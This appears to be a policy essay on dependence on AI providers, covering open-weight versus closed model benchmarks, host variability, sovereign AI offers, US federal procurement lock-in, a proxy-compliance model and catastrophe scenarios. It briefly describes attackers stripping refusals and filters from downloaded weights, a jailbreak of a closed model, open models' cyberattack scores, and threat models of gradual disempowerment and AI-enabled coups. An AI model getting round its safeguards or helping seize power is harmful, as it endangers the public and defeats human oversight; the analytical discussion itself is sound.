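The strongest open-weight models in December 2026 include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Amazon (2026) published scores for all three and for leading closed models when it released Ergo.

| Model | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's unpublished coding tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | Professional work (GDPval-AA) |
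|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 | 89.0 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 | 86.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 | 87.5 |

On the public coding test, the best open model is slightly ahead of the closed ones. On coding tasks that Amazon kept out of its training data, the best open model is 20 points behind, and on very long tasks the best closed model scores three and a half times as high. Developers may have tuned their models to do well on public tests, or the unpublished tasks may be harder. Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, which could favour Ergo over other open models, but that would not explain why rivals' closed models beat it.

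The scores for professional work are all close together. A city using a model to draft letters might notice little difference, but a company that leaves an agent to work alone for days would notice a large one.

Developers' own figures may be unreliable. In late October, a week before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and reported that it scored 41% on a test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amazon measured 30%, close to what Mistral had reported for an earlier preview. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, judged Large 4 "mid-pack".

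The gap between open and closed models also changes from month to month. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap looks steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. A customer who can accept that lag therefore has a good alternative.

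### One model, many hosts

Most customers who choose an open model rent it from a host, because few can afford the chips. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much hosts differ, using records from the last quarter of 2025 at AI Ping, a Chinese service that sends customers' requests to different hosts. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered the same widely used DeepSeek models.

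Most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but the service varied much more. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts, compared with nearly 5% at others. Hosts also set different limits on how much text a model could take in at once, so a long tenancy file might fit at one host but be too long for another advertising the same model.

Some hosts reported failures in ways that software could easily miss, such as sending an empty reply with a success code. A benefits system that relied on the code could record a claim as complete when the model had produced nothing. Request formats further narrowed the choice of hosts. On average, each tested model was available from about 12 of 18 hosts in OpenAI's format, but from fewer than four in Anthropic's.

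These differences also let customers save money. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among hosts of one open model would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests by 38% compared with the official price. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which gains when customers use a service to choose among hosts, and they didn't check whether the cheaper answers were equally good.

A shared name doesn't guarantee identical weights. A host may store the weights less precisely to save memory, add its own safety filter or tune the model, so a service that runs an open model can still change without notice. Unlike a user of GPT-4o, though, the customer can compare the service with a fixed copy and move to another host, or keep the copy for an emergency.

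### What countries get when they buy sovereign AI

States have far more money than councils, and many now want "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose data, hardware, models or legal status they control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examines what five American companies sell under that name. Each offer gives a country control over some layers of the supply chain and leaves others with the seller.

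| Offer | What the country or its local operator controls | What stays with the American supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory" | The data centre, the data and the choice of model | Chip design and supply, and software that is costly to rewrite for other chips |
| Microsoft, Google or Amazon cloud with extra controls | Where the data stay and, in some cases, the encryption keys | Ownership and operation of the cloud, which remains exposed to US law |
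| Cloud run by a local partner | Daily operation, staff access and the law that governs the data | The underlying cloud technology |
| Disconnected cloud | The site, the staff and a system cut off from the supplier's network | The underlying technology |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local storage and some adaptation to local languages and needs | The model, which the country cannot inspect or modify |

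The offers have spread quickly. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 OpenAI for Countries projects and Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries. They conclude that such offers more often rearrange dependence than remove it.

The cloud with extra controls is the weakest protection against a shutdown. A ministry that holds its own encryption keys can stop Microsoft from reading its files, but not from cutting off the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, which suggests they consider such an order possible. A court challenge may come too late, as it would have for Anthropic in June.

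France has two clouds that use American technology but are run by French companies. Thales, a defence company, owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and two other firms own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Both clouds aim to keep data beyond the reach of American authorities. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud gives weaker legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, although staff in the EU operate it.

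A country running an open-weight model in its own data centre would have kept its service throughout June. It would still need Nvidia's chips to expand, and the American government can also block those. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, for example, arrived late because of American export controls. A supplier can also change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved a large data-centre project in Britain.

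Meinhardt and colleagues relied on public announcements and didn't test any of the controls. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to their institute, and one of the four researchers advises Google. These ties might have made them more lenient toward the companies, so their criticism is somewhat more credible.

Complete independence is probably the wrong goal. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, observe that if sovereignty means building the whole supply chain, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it. Other countries can still influence technology through rules, standards and their buying power. Tabassi (2026), writing for Brookings, warns that sovereign AI can turn into protectionism or waste public money on duplicate projects, and suggests relying on alliances instead. Whether a country builds its own systems or relies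 on allies, it gains most by improving its alternatives where they are worst. For example, having three suppliers is of limited use if they all need the same chips and the country might lose access to those chips.

### Models built with public support

Some governments help to build models as well as buying access to them. In April 2025, India's IT ministry chose Sarvam AI to develop the country's first home-grown foundation model, an open model planned to have 120 billion parameters. The government also rents out chips at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour. At that rate, the chip time used to train Mistral's much larger Large 4 would cost about 380 million rupees, or roughly $4 million. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter model on 4,000 chips over about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The cost estimate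 is rough because the subsidy covers part of the real cost, the chips differ, and salaries and failed experiments are left out.

Nigeria's government worked with a local company, Awarri, on N-ATLAS, an open model for African languages. The case for N-ATLAS and for India's Sarvam rests more on language and local law than on raw ability. Sarvam's voice assistant, for example, is meant to understand a caller's dialect and keep the recording on Indian servers. Meinhardt and colleagues describe these promises but don't test the models or count their users. They add that developers usually build local models by adapting American open-weight ones, and that all the companies they reviewed still depend on foreign chips, clouds or models.

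Such a model can be useful without beating Claude. If it handles benefit enquiries in Yoruba or Tamil better than a closed American model does, it is the better choice for that work and strengthens the government's position in the next negotiation. The investment is wasted if ministries pay for the model but their staff keep using ChatGPT.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open models on most of the public tests that Amazon reported, so a customer who leaves an American provider may come to depend on a Chinese one. Self-hosting solves part of this problem because the prompts stay on the customer's machines and the weights don't include filters that run on the developer's servers, like the one that replaced Yi-large's answer about Xi Jinping.

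Open-weight models retain any slant from their training. If a developer removed every account of a massacre from the training text, the downloaded model lacks that information wherever it runs. A customer can train the model to stop refusing political questions and can supply missing documents, but must first know what is missing. An audit of a downloaded copy stays valid because the developer cannot change that copy afterwards. The slant hardly matters to a council that uses the model to answer questions about bin collection, but a school that uses it to teach modern history should test for it.

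Customers may also lose access to newer Chinese models. China's draft export controls would not affect copies people have already downloaded, but they could let the government hold back later releases. The government may rarely do so, since AsiaOne reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to stay freely exportable. A customer whose model was four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind after a year without a replacement.

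Amazon and Mistral are both seeking customers for their open-weight models. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that Amazon's customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company. Mistral is courting businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Ergo scores less than four points below Kimi on the public coding test, but the gap is larger on a test of scientific computing tasks, where Ergo scores 21.3 and Kimi 35.7. Releasing one open-weight model doesn't oblige either company to release another.

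### Weights that nobody can recall

Downloaded weights protect users from losing access to a model, but they also prevent the provider from withdrawing it when it is misused. When officials told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak, the company could take the model down the same day and bring it back with a new classifier. It can also close the account of someone who uses Claude to attack a hospital. Neither measure works on downloaded weights, because an attacker can run the model privately, train away its refusals and leave out any filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) makes the same point, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) extends it to biological capabilities.

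Open models can now do serious harm. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on British and American tests of cyberattack ability in July 2026, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. AISI found that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The US government cut off every customer's access to Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. Five months after Mythos 5's release, anyone could download a model with comparable results on these tests.

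The people put at risk by the release of an open model have no say in it and may gain nothing from it. The model strengthens a council's bargaining position, but it also gives criminals a tool to use against a clinic with old software in another country. A single developer can make the decision for everyone, and a mistaken release can't be undone, whereas a council that overpays its provider can renegotiate the next year. On this view, some dependence on guarded providers is the lesser evil, and releasing open models becomes more dangerous as they become better alternatives to those providers.

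### Slower releases, safer training and public hosting

Defenders with early access to closed models may have time to repair flaws before open models catch up. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. This head start helps only organisations that install the repairs, and a clinic with old software may not install them.

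Defenders can also use open models. A European bank that couldn't get Mythos in June could run Mistral Large 4 on its own computers, and no American company could cut it off. Mistral says the model handles legitimate security work without unnecessary refusals and turns down 96.6% of malicious requests. That rate may not hold for a downloaded copy, since its owner can train the refusals away.

Removing dangerous material from the training data should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried this by reducing the hacking data before it published the weights. AISI's results suggest that the reduction didn't go far enough. Hacking skill overlaps with programming skill, which most customers want, so a developer may not be able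 to remove one and keep the other.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publishes the weights later. Mistral planned about three weeks of tests with developers, security specialists and governments. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and had published the weights by 5 November. A delay helps only if bad results can stop the release, but both companies had already announced a date. Mistral also kept training its model during the three weeks and improved it considerably, so tests of the preview did not fully apply to the released model.

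A stronger reply to the safety objection is that most customers don't need a dangerous model to leave their provider. Derby needs one that answers questions about council tax and repairs, and models well below the frontier can do that. Developers could publish those and hold back models that exceed a danger threshold in hacking or biology. This would limit ordinary customers' options very little, though a bank that needs a frontier model for its defences would still have to ask someone for access.

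Public hosting could help with that remaining case. A national computing centre would hold the weights of a powerful model and let hospitals, councils and banks use it through accounts. The developer couldn't withdraw the model at will if the contract and the law gave the centre a lasting right to it. Because users would never receive the weights, the centre could keep the safeguards in place and shut out abusers. It could also run ordinary open models for small councils and spread the cost of the chips among them.

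This arrangement can't retrieve weights that are already public, and it moves some of the provider's power to the centre. A government could use that power to slant answers or cut off a critic. Two or three centres under separate control would reduce that risk but cost more. Each would also need engineers a public employer can afford and a budget that outlasts one government.

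## How government failure makes dependence last

Portability laws and public computing centres rely on governments to buy carefully and enforce their own rules. A government that depends on the same few AI providers as everyone else may do neither well, and its dependence can reinforce itself. A provider offers its service almost free, and agencies build their work around it. When the contract comes up for renewal, they have little bargaining power, and they hesitate to act against a company they cannot do without. The rules they write then suit existing suppliers, fewer rivals survive, and the next contract is harder to move to another provider. This is a form of entrenchment, in which those who hold power make it harder to take away.

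The loop stops if any of these steps fails. For example, an agency that accepts a cheap offer and leaves when the price rises has saved some money without becoming dependent.

### From one dollar to a metered bill

The largest test so far is in the US federal government. The near-free agreements of August 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were part of OneGov, a GSA programme. GSA soon added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025). By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, and the tools were available to about 3.4 million people in government, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

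A dollar does not cover the cost of running a leading model for a whole department. Federal purchasing rules include a warning to officials about "buying in", which means bidding below cost and expecting to recover the money later. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, applied that warning to OneGov. She told a webinar that the deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but that people dread moving their projects and habits to another assistant. In a March 2026 paper that FedScoop quotes, she predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that subsidised AI prices can lock in businesses in the same way.

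The first renewals were milder than this suggests.

| Provider | Price in 2025 | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off token prices until the end of 2028, no minimum purchase |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off token prices, no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 until 28 February 2027, after two extensions |

The OpenAI terms come from GSA (2026), the Anthropic terms from Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), and the Google terms from Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

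Paying by the token is still a big change from paying a dollar. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use 2 million tokens a month, at a list price of $5 per million. With a 50% discount, it pays $600,000 a year. If 500 of them start running coding agents that each use another 100 million tokens a month, the bill rises by $1.5 million a year. A small group of heavy users can drive up costs this way, and Wilkinson reports that analysts at Gartner and Forrester have both warned about such costs.

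GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If it measured those savings against normal prices, each employee's access would have cost roughly $400 without the promotion.

The new terms make leaving easier in one respect, because an agency commits to no minimum and can move half its work from ChatGPT to Gemini next month without a penalty. The discount is a percentage, so OpenAI could still raise the bill by raising its list price, but it would have to charge its private customers more too. Agencies' ability to leave will face a harder test at the end of 2028, when they will have had more than three years to build their work around the models.

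### The health department's contract

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has already struggled to replace a provider. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the department announced it would give Anthropic an interim contract without a competition. HHS had rolled out Claude to its workforce ten months earlier and now argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Other assistants do all of these things, and Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence.

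But the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had started moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. HHS also plans a competition that could give contracts to several companies. Eight days after HHS's notice, GSA announced the 40% discount on Claude, so the department's weak position did not obviously raise its price. Still, the department has made its next negotiation harder by publicly calling its supplier irreplaceable.

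OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), a memo from the White House budget office meant to prevent this, directed agencies to pay careful attention to data portability and interoperability. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the memo also recommended contract terms on transparent pricing and on transferring knowledge, data and models. The $1 offers followed four months later. Their public sales pages dealt mainly with what happened when the price ended. Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's subscriptions would lapse unless renewed, and Anthropic's page gave only the date when access expired. None of these terms specifies what an agency may take with it when it leaves.

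GSA did not propose a standard contract clause for AI until March 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the clause's portability rules as an attempt to prevent lock-in. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final version took effect on 19 October, the day of the HHS notice, with changes that industry groups had requested. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version applies to new contracts and that formal rulemaking is still to come.

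The final clause usefully combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and a chance for the buyer to run its own tests, as Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. An agency that receives 60 days' notice but cannot try the new model until day 59 has very little time to decide whether to leave.

### How lock-in weakens enforcement

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model to explain why an AI supplier can meet the standard that buyers check yet do too little about the harm its system keeps causing. They call this proxy compliance.

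The supplier moves first and chooses two things. One is how open its system is to inspection (*t*), and the other is how much it does to prevent harm (*e*). The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system (*m*). Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without precautions. A regulator can punish the supplier only if there is evidence, which appears with probability

*p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*).

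The numbers α and β measure how much openness and monitoring each help to produce evidence.

The buyer's rules set a minimum level of openness that the supplier must meet to sell its system. The supplier offers no more than this minimum, because further openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely.

The customer monitors the system only as much as the resulting evidence justifies. That evidence is valuable if it helps the customer win compensation or leave. Without switching costs, it would let the customer recover a fraction δ of its loss. With switching costs, that fraction falls to δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is an index of lock-in, not a sum of money. At *s* = 9, the evidence is worth a tenth of what it would be without switching costs, so the customer monitors less.

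The supplier expects this and chooses its precautions accordingly:

*e* = (λ*F*/*k*)(*H* + Δ).

Here λ*F* is the size of the penalty and *k* is the cost of precautions. *H* increases with openness and monitoring, and Δ is the extra risk of punishment from independent audits. When a locked-in customer stops monitoring, *H* falls and the supplier takes fewer precautions, although its documents still meet the minimum.

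In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the risk without precautions is 0.6. The table gives their results for *s* = 9 and *s* = 1, and the same equations give the two extremes.

| Customer's position, without independent audits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| It can never leave | 0.42 |
| High switching costs (*s* = 9) | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs (*s* = 1) | 0.27 |
| Leaving costs nothing | 0.21 |

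Free exit halves the harm but does not eliminate it, because the customer still cannot see everything. Independent audits can eliminate it at any level of lock-in if Δ is at least 0.42. Burnat and Davidson's combined reform sets Δ at 1, so in that scenario audits would eliminate the harm even without portability. The example therefore supports independent inspection more strongly than it supports exit.

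The result depends on strong assumptions, which may make the problem look worse than it is. In the model, a buyer accepts any supplier that meets the minimum standard of openness, however well the system works. Real buyers sometimes test for results, as Nevada did when it refused to use its appeals tool until it was accurate enough. The model also has only one supplier, one customer and one round, so a supplier cannot lose future sales because of a bad reputation.

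The model probably makes the outcome look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the customer suffers from the harm and so has a reason to look for it. In the model, a customer with less to lose monitors less. Michigan's unemployment agency lost little when its software wrongly accused people of fraud, and the claimants who suffered had no contract to enforce.

The model also fixes the penalties and switching costs in advance, so it explains only one step of the loop and cannot show whether weak enforcement leads to more lock-in later. Its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from data.

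A real case in cloud security shares some of these features. Cloud companies that want federal customers must pass a review called FedRAMP, but they pay the assessors who examine them. ProPublica reports, based on a former FedRAMP reviewer's account, that two assessment firms recommended Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud for government customers, although they could not fully vet it. One of the firms denied this. FedRAMP had created a private channel for assessors who feared angering their clients. An audit like this may satisfy a purchasing rule while adding little to Δ.

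### Who can afford the rules

Burnat and Davidson cite earlier work that found that the cost of complying with regulation can strengthen the firms that already dominate a market. Large firms spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales. A new AI company must usually pass the FedRAMP review before it can sell a cloud service to an agency. GSA's June draft of its AI clause added duties for four kinds of company in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the firm that delivers the finished application (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The main contractor has to work out which company fills which role and put the right terms in each subcontract.

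Evidence from Europe's privacy law partly supports the concern. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

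Legislators can also limit the regulatory burden on small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that rents a model to answer tenants' questions earns far less than that.

Existing suppliers don't always want rules that exclude their rivals. GSA's March draft banned foreign AI components, and the June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits from open models.

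Preferring American models may be sensible for security, but it reduces agencies' choice. An agency that cannot use China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has to choose Ergo or another permitted model, and its American providers know that.

### Five years on British clouds

In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported after its cloud inquiry that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The CMA blamed technical differences between clouds and providers' fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage by making some Microsoft software more expensive to run on them. Customers seem to find AI models much easier to replace than cloud providers, since 11% of the enterprise teams in Menlo Ventures' survey had changed their AI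 provider within a year.

The inquiry did not order either company to change anything. It recommended that the CMA open a separate investigation early in 2026, under newer powers to impose lasting rules on companies with "strategic market status". The CMA's Google search case suggests how long this takes. The CMA opened that case in January 2025, gave Google the status in October and ordered it to let publishers withhold content from AI answers in June 2026, 17 months after the start. At the same pace, a cloud case opened in early 2026 would produce its first order in the middle of 2027, almost five years after the communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying the market in October 2022. Derby's council bought its AI assistants during that period.

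Even a slow inquiry can change what companies do. In early 2024, with the British case under way and the EU's Data Act approaching, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their data-transfer fees for customers who left completely. Those customers still faced the technical work of moving and the licensing problem.

### State laws and a national rule

In the United States, the companies and their critics also disagree about which level of government should make the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In the order, he also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a federal law that would override state rules.

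An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have continued to prepare for enforcement. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's Responsible AI Safety Education Act and other AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

The case for one rule across all states is strongest for companies that sell the same model everywhere. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 to comply with one state's reporting law, and each further state costs another $100,000 because its forms and definitions differ. Complying in twenty states would cost $2.1 million, which is trivial for Google but could ruin a firm with $5 million in sales. California can also end up setting policy for people in other states, who can't vote there, if companies find it cheapest to follow the strictest law nationwide.

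The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national standard. States can respond to harms that Congress has no time to address, as Michigan did when it outlawed fraud findings based only on a computer's comparison of records. Lobbying fifty legislatures also takes more effort than lobbying one. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours a single national approach. But the Senate's vote against the ban suggests that spending of this kind does not always succeed.

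The effect of a national law depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum standard. A minimum protects people in states that do nothing and lets other states go further, but companies still face rules that vary by state. The 2025 order called for a federal law that would not override state laws on child protection or on the states' own purchase and use of AI. Under such a law, Nevada could still decide how its referees use Google's tool, but might not be able to regulate how Google builds the model.

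### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments avoid the slow process of legislation. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the timetable that followed in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

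A joint promise is fast. It also helps with the fear a company may have of losing ground to rivals if it alone pays for an audit, because that fear is weaker when six competitors accept the same duty. But the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that caused trouble at FedRAMP.

A signatory that misses a deadline breaks a promise but not the law. It may suffer bad publicity, and if it falsely told customers that it had complied, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception. Officials could also punish it informally, by buying from someone else or by being less helpful the next time it needs a licence. Informal punishment may work, but officials could just as easily use it against a company that had displeased the government for other reasons.

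Wang and colleagues (2025) used company disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, the commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights from theft, though some companies may have taken security measures they chose not to publish. Burnat and Davidson regard the study as consistent with their model, in which firms produce visible signs of responsibility more readily than they do the costly work behind them.

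### Why the cause of failure matters

Officials can fail to control AI providers because the industry has won them over, they lack the skill or money, or they act too late. They may also want the provider's power for themselves. A measure that helps with one of these problems can make another worse.

| Failure | A sign of it | What helps | What could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials repeatedly favour suppliers over the public without good reasons | Auditors whom suppliers neither choose nor pay, and published contacts with industry | More powers for the same officials |
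| Incapacity | Contracts lack audit and exit terms that officials wanted | Engineers, standard contracts and joint purchasing | More duties without staff |
| Delay | Findings come years before remedies | Deadlines and temporary orders | Another review |
| A state that wants control | Officials demand unlimited use of a model | Courts, legislative limits and several independent suppliers | A larger government share of AI |

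GSA's clause is hard to classify. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's own terms of use. The government was seeking control, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the same words. Companies protested, which helped to narrow the licence in the June draft to the purposes of each contract. This limit protects the public from a government that might misuse a model. The June draft also confirmed that suppliers need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. That is less welcome, because it may leave an agency in the same position as Houston's school district, which could not explain its own teachers' scores.

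Military contracts offer better evidence of incapacity. Tillipman (2026) examined OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which allows any lawful use. The agreement gives the Pentagon the formal right to decide, but OpenAI keeps much of the real authority because it runs the model only in its own cloud and controls the safety systems around it. In practice, OpenAI may restrict the military more than Anthropic's written conditions would have. Tillipman considers the government's failure to secure transparency and audit rights more serious than the public argument over permitted uses. More technical staff would help, but Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, said in 2026 that its Tech Force programme had 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal.

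Capture is the hardest government failure to prove, because an overworked official may sign the same poor contract as a captured one. HHS probably could have ended up with its no-bid award without being captured. It gave Claude to its staff in December 2025 under an offer that everyone knew was temporary, and ten months later it was still preparing the competition for a replacement.

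## Whether dependence could end in catastrophe

A catastrophe would require control that is extensive, does severe harm and leaves people no practical way to take it back. If HHS overpays for Claude because it cannot replace the model, taxpayers lose money, but a later government can still hold a competition or cancel the contract. Some people lost their homes because of Michigan's false fraud findings, but the state switched off the system and changed the law. Dependence on electricity is extensive and practically irreversible, but it does people far more good than harm.

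Stead and Hobbs use a similar test in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI would have to help one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and help them entrench that power so firmly that nobody could meaningfully contest or reverse it. Evidence for one part of this definition doesn't establish the others. High market shares, for example, show that a company has acquired some power, but not that it harms people or that its position will last.

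Who loses control, and over what, also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A council gives up a little control when it lets an assistant word its letters, and much more when it can no longer decide who gets a house. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it.

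### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society through many ordinary decisions to use AI, with no coup and no sudden leap in what AI can do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
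2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need and weakens the deliberate acts too.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence in one system makes it harder to defend influence in the others.
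6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to secure even their own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain how an economy depends on people. Shops sell it because customers have money, and most customers earn that money by doing useful work. Pay for work has stayed near 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

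Emerson's theory of power leads to the same conclusion about states. A government needs its citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrative work, and one funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would need them less. So far, even brutal governments have needed their subjects, which has given those subjects some influence.

This outcome could happen even if few people want it. Firms that keep a person in charge of every decision may lose business to firms that don't. If Nevada expected AI to decide all its benefit appeals within five years, it would have little reason to train new referees now. Voters could protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI can use some of those profits to lobby against such laws, and each success gives them more to spend.

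Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is growing.

The argument depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. Wages kept their share of the economy through a century of tractors and computers because people found other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. But people can have influence without being economically useful. Governments court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. That influence lasts only as long as officials and soldiers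 respect election results.

### What switching providers can and cannot prevent

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a dominant AI provider. Suppose an insurer can process claims with human staff for £40 million a year or with AI for £10 million. If its AI provider treats it badly, it can switch to a rival for about the same price. Going back to human staff would cost an extra £30 million a year, which its competitors wouldn't have to pay. Easy switching therefore protects the insurer from a bad provider, but it doesn't protect the clerks' jobs. It may speed up their replacement, because a firm that doesn't fear lock-in will automate more readily.

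Provider control could make the process harder to stop. Income that once went to millions of workers would go to a few companies, which could use it to influence politics. Those companies would also shape what voters read, although the experiment with eight weeks of hidden arguments suggests that changing people's minds is harder than one might expect. A government that ran its offices on these companies' models would risk its own services if it confronted the companies.

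Being able to work without AI matters more for this danger than being able to change provider. A city that keeps enough trained staff to process urgent claims by hand protects itself against a shutdown and preserves the knowledge it would need to return to working without AI.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster route to catastrophe. Someone trying to seize a country needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if they refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this safeguard.

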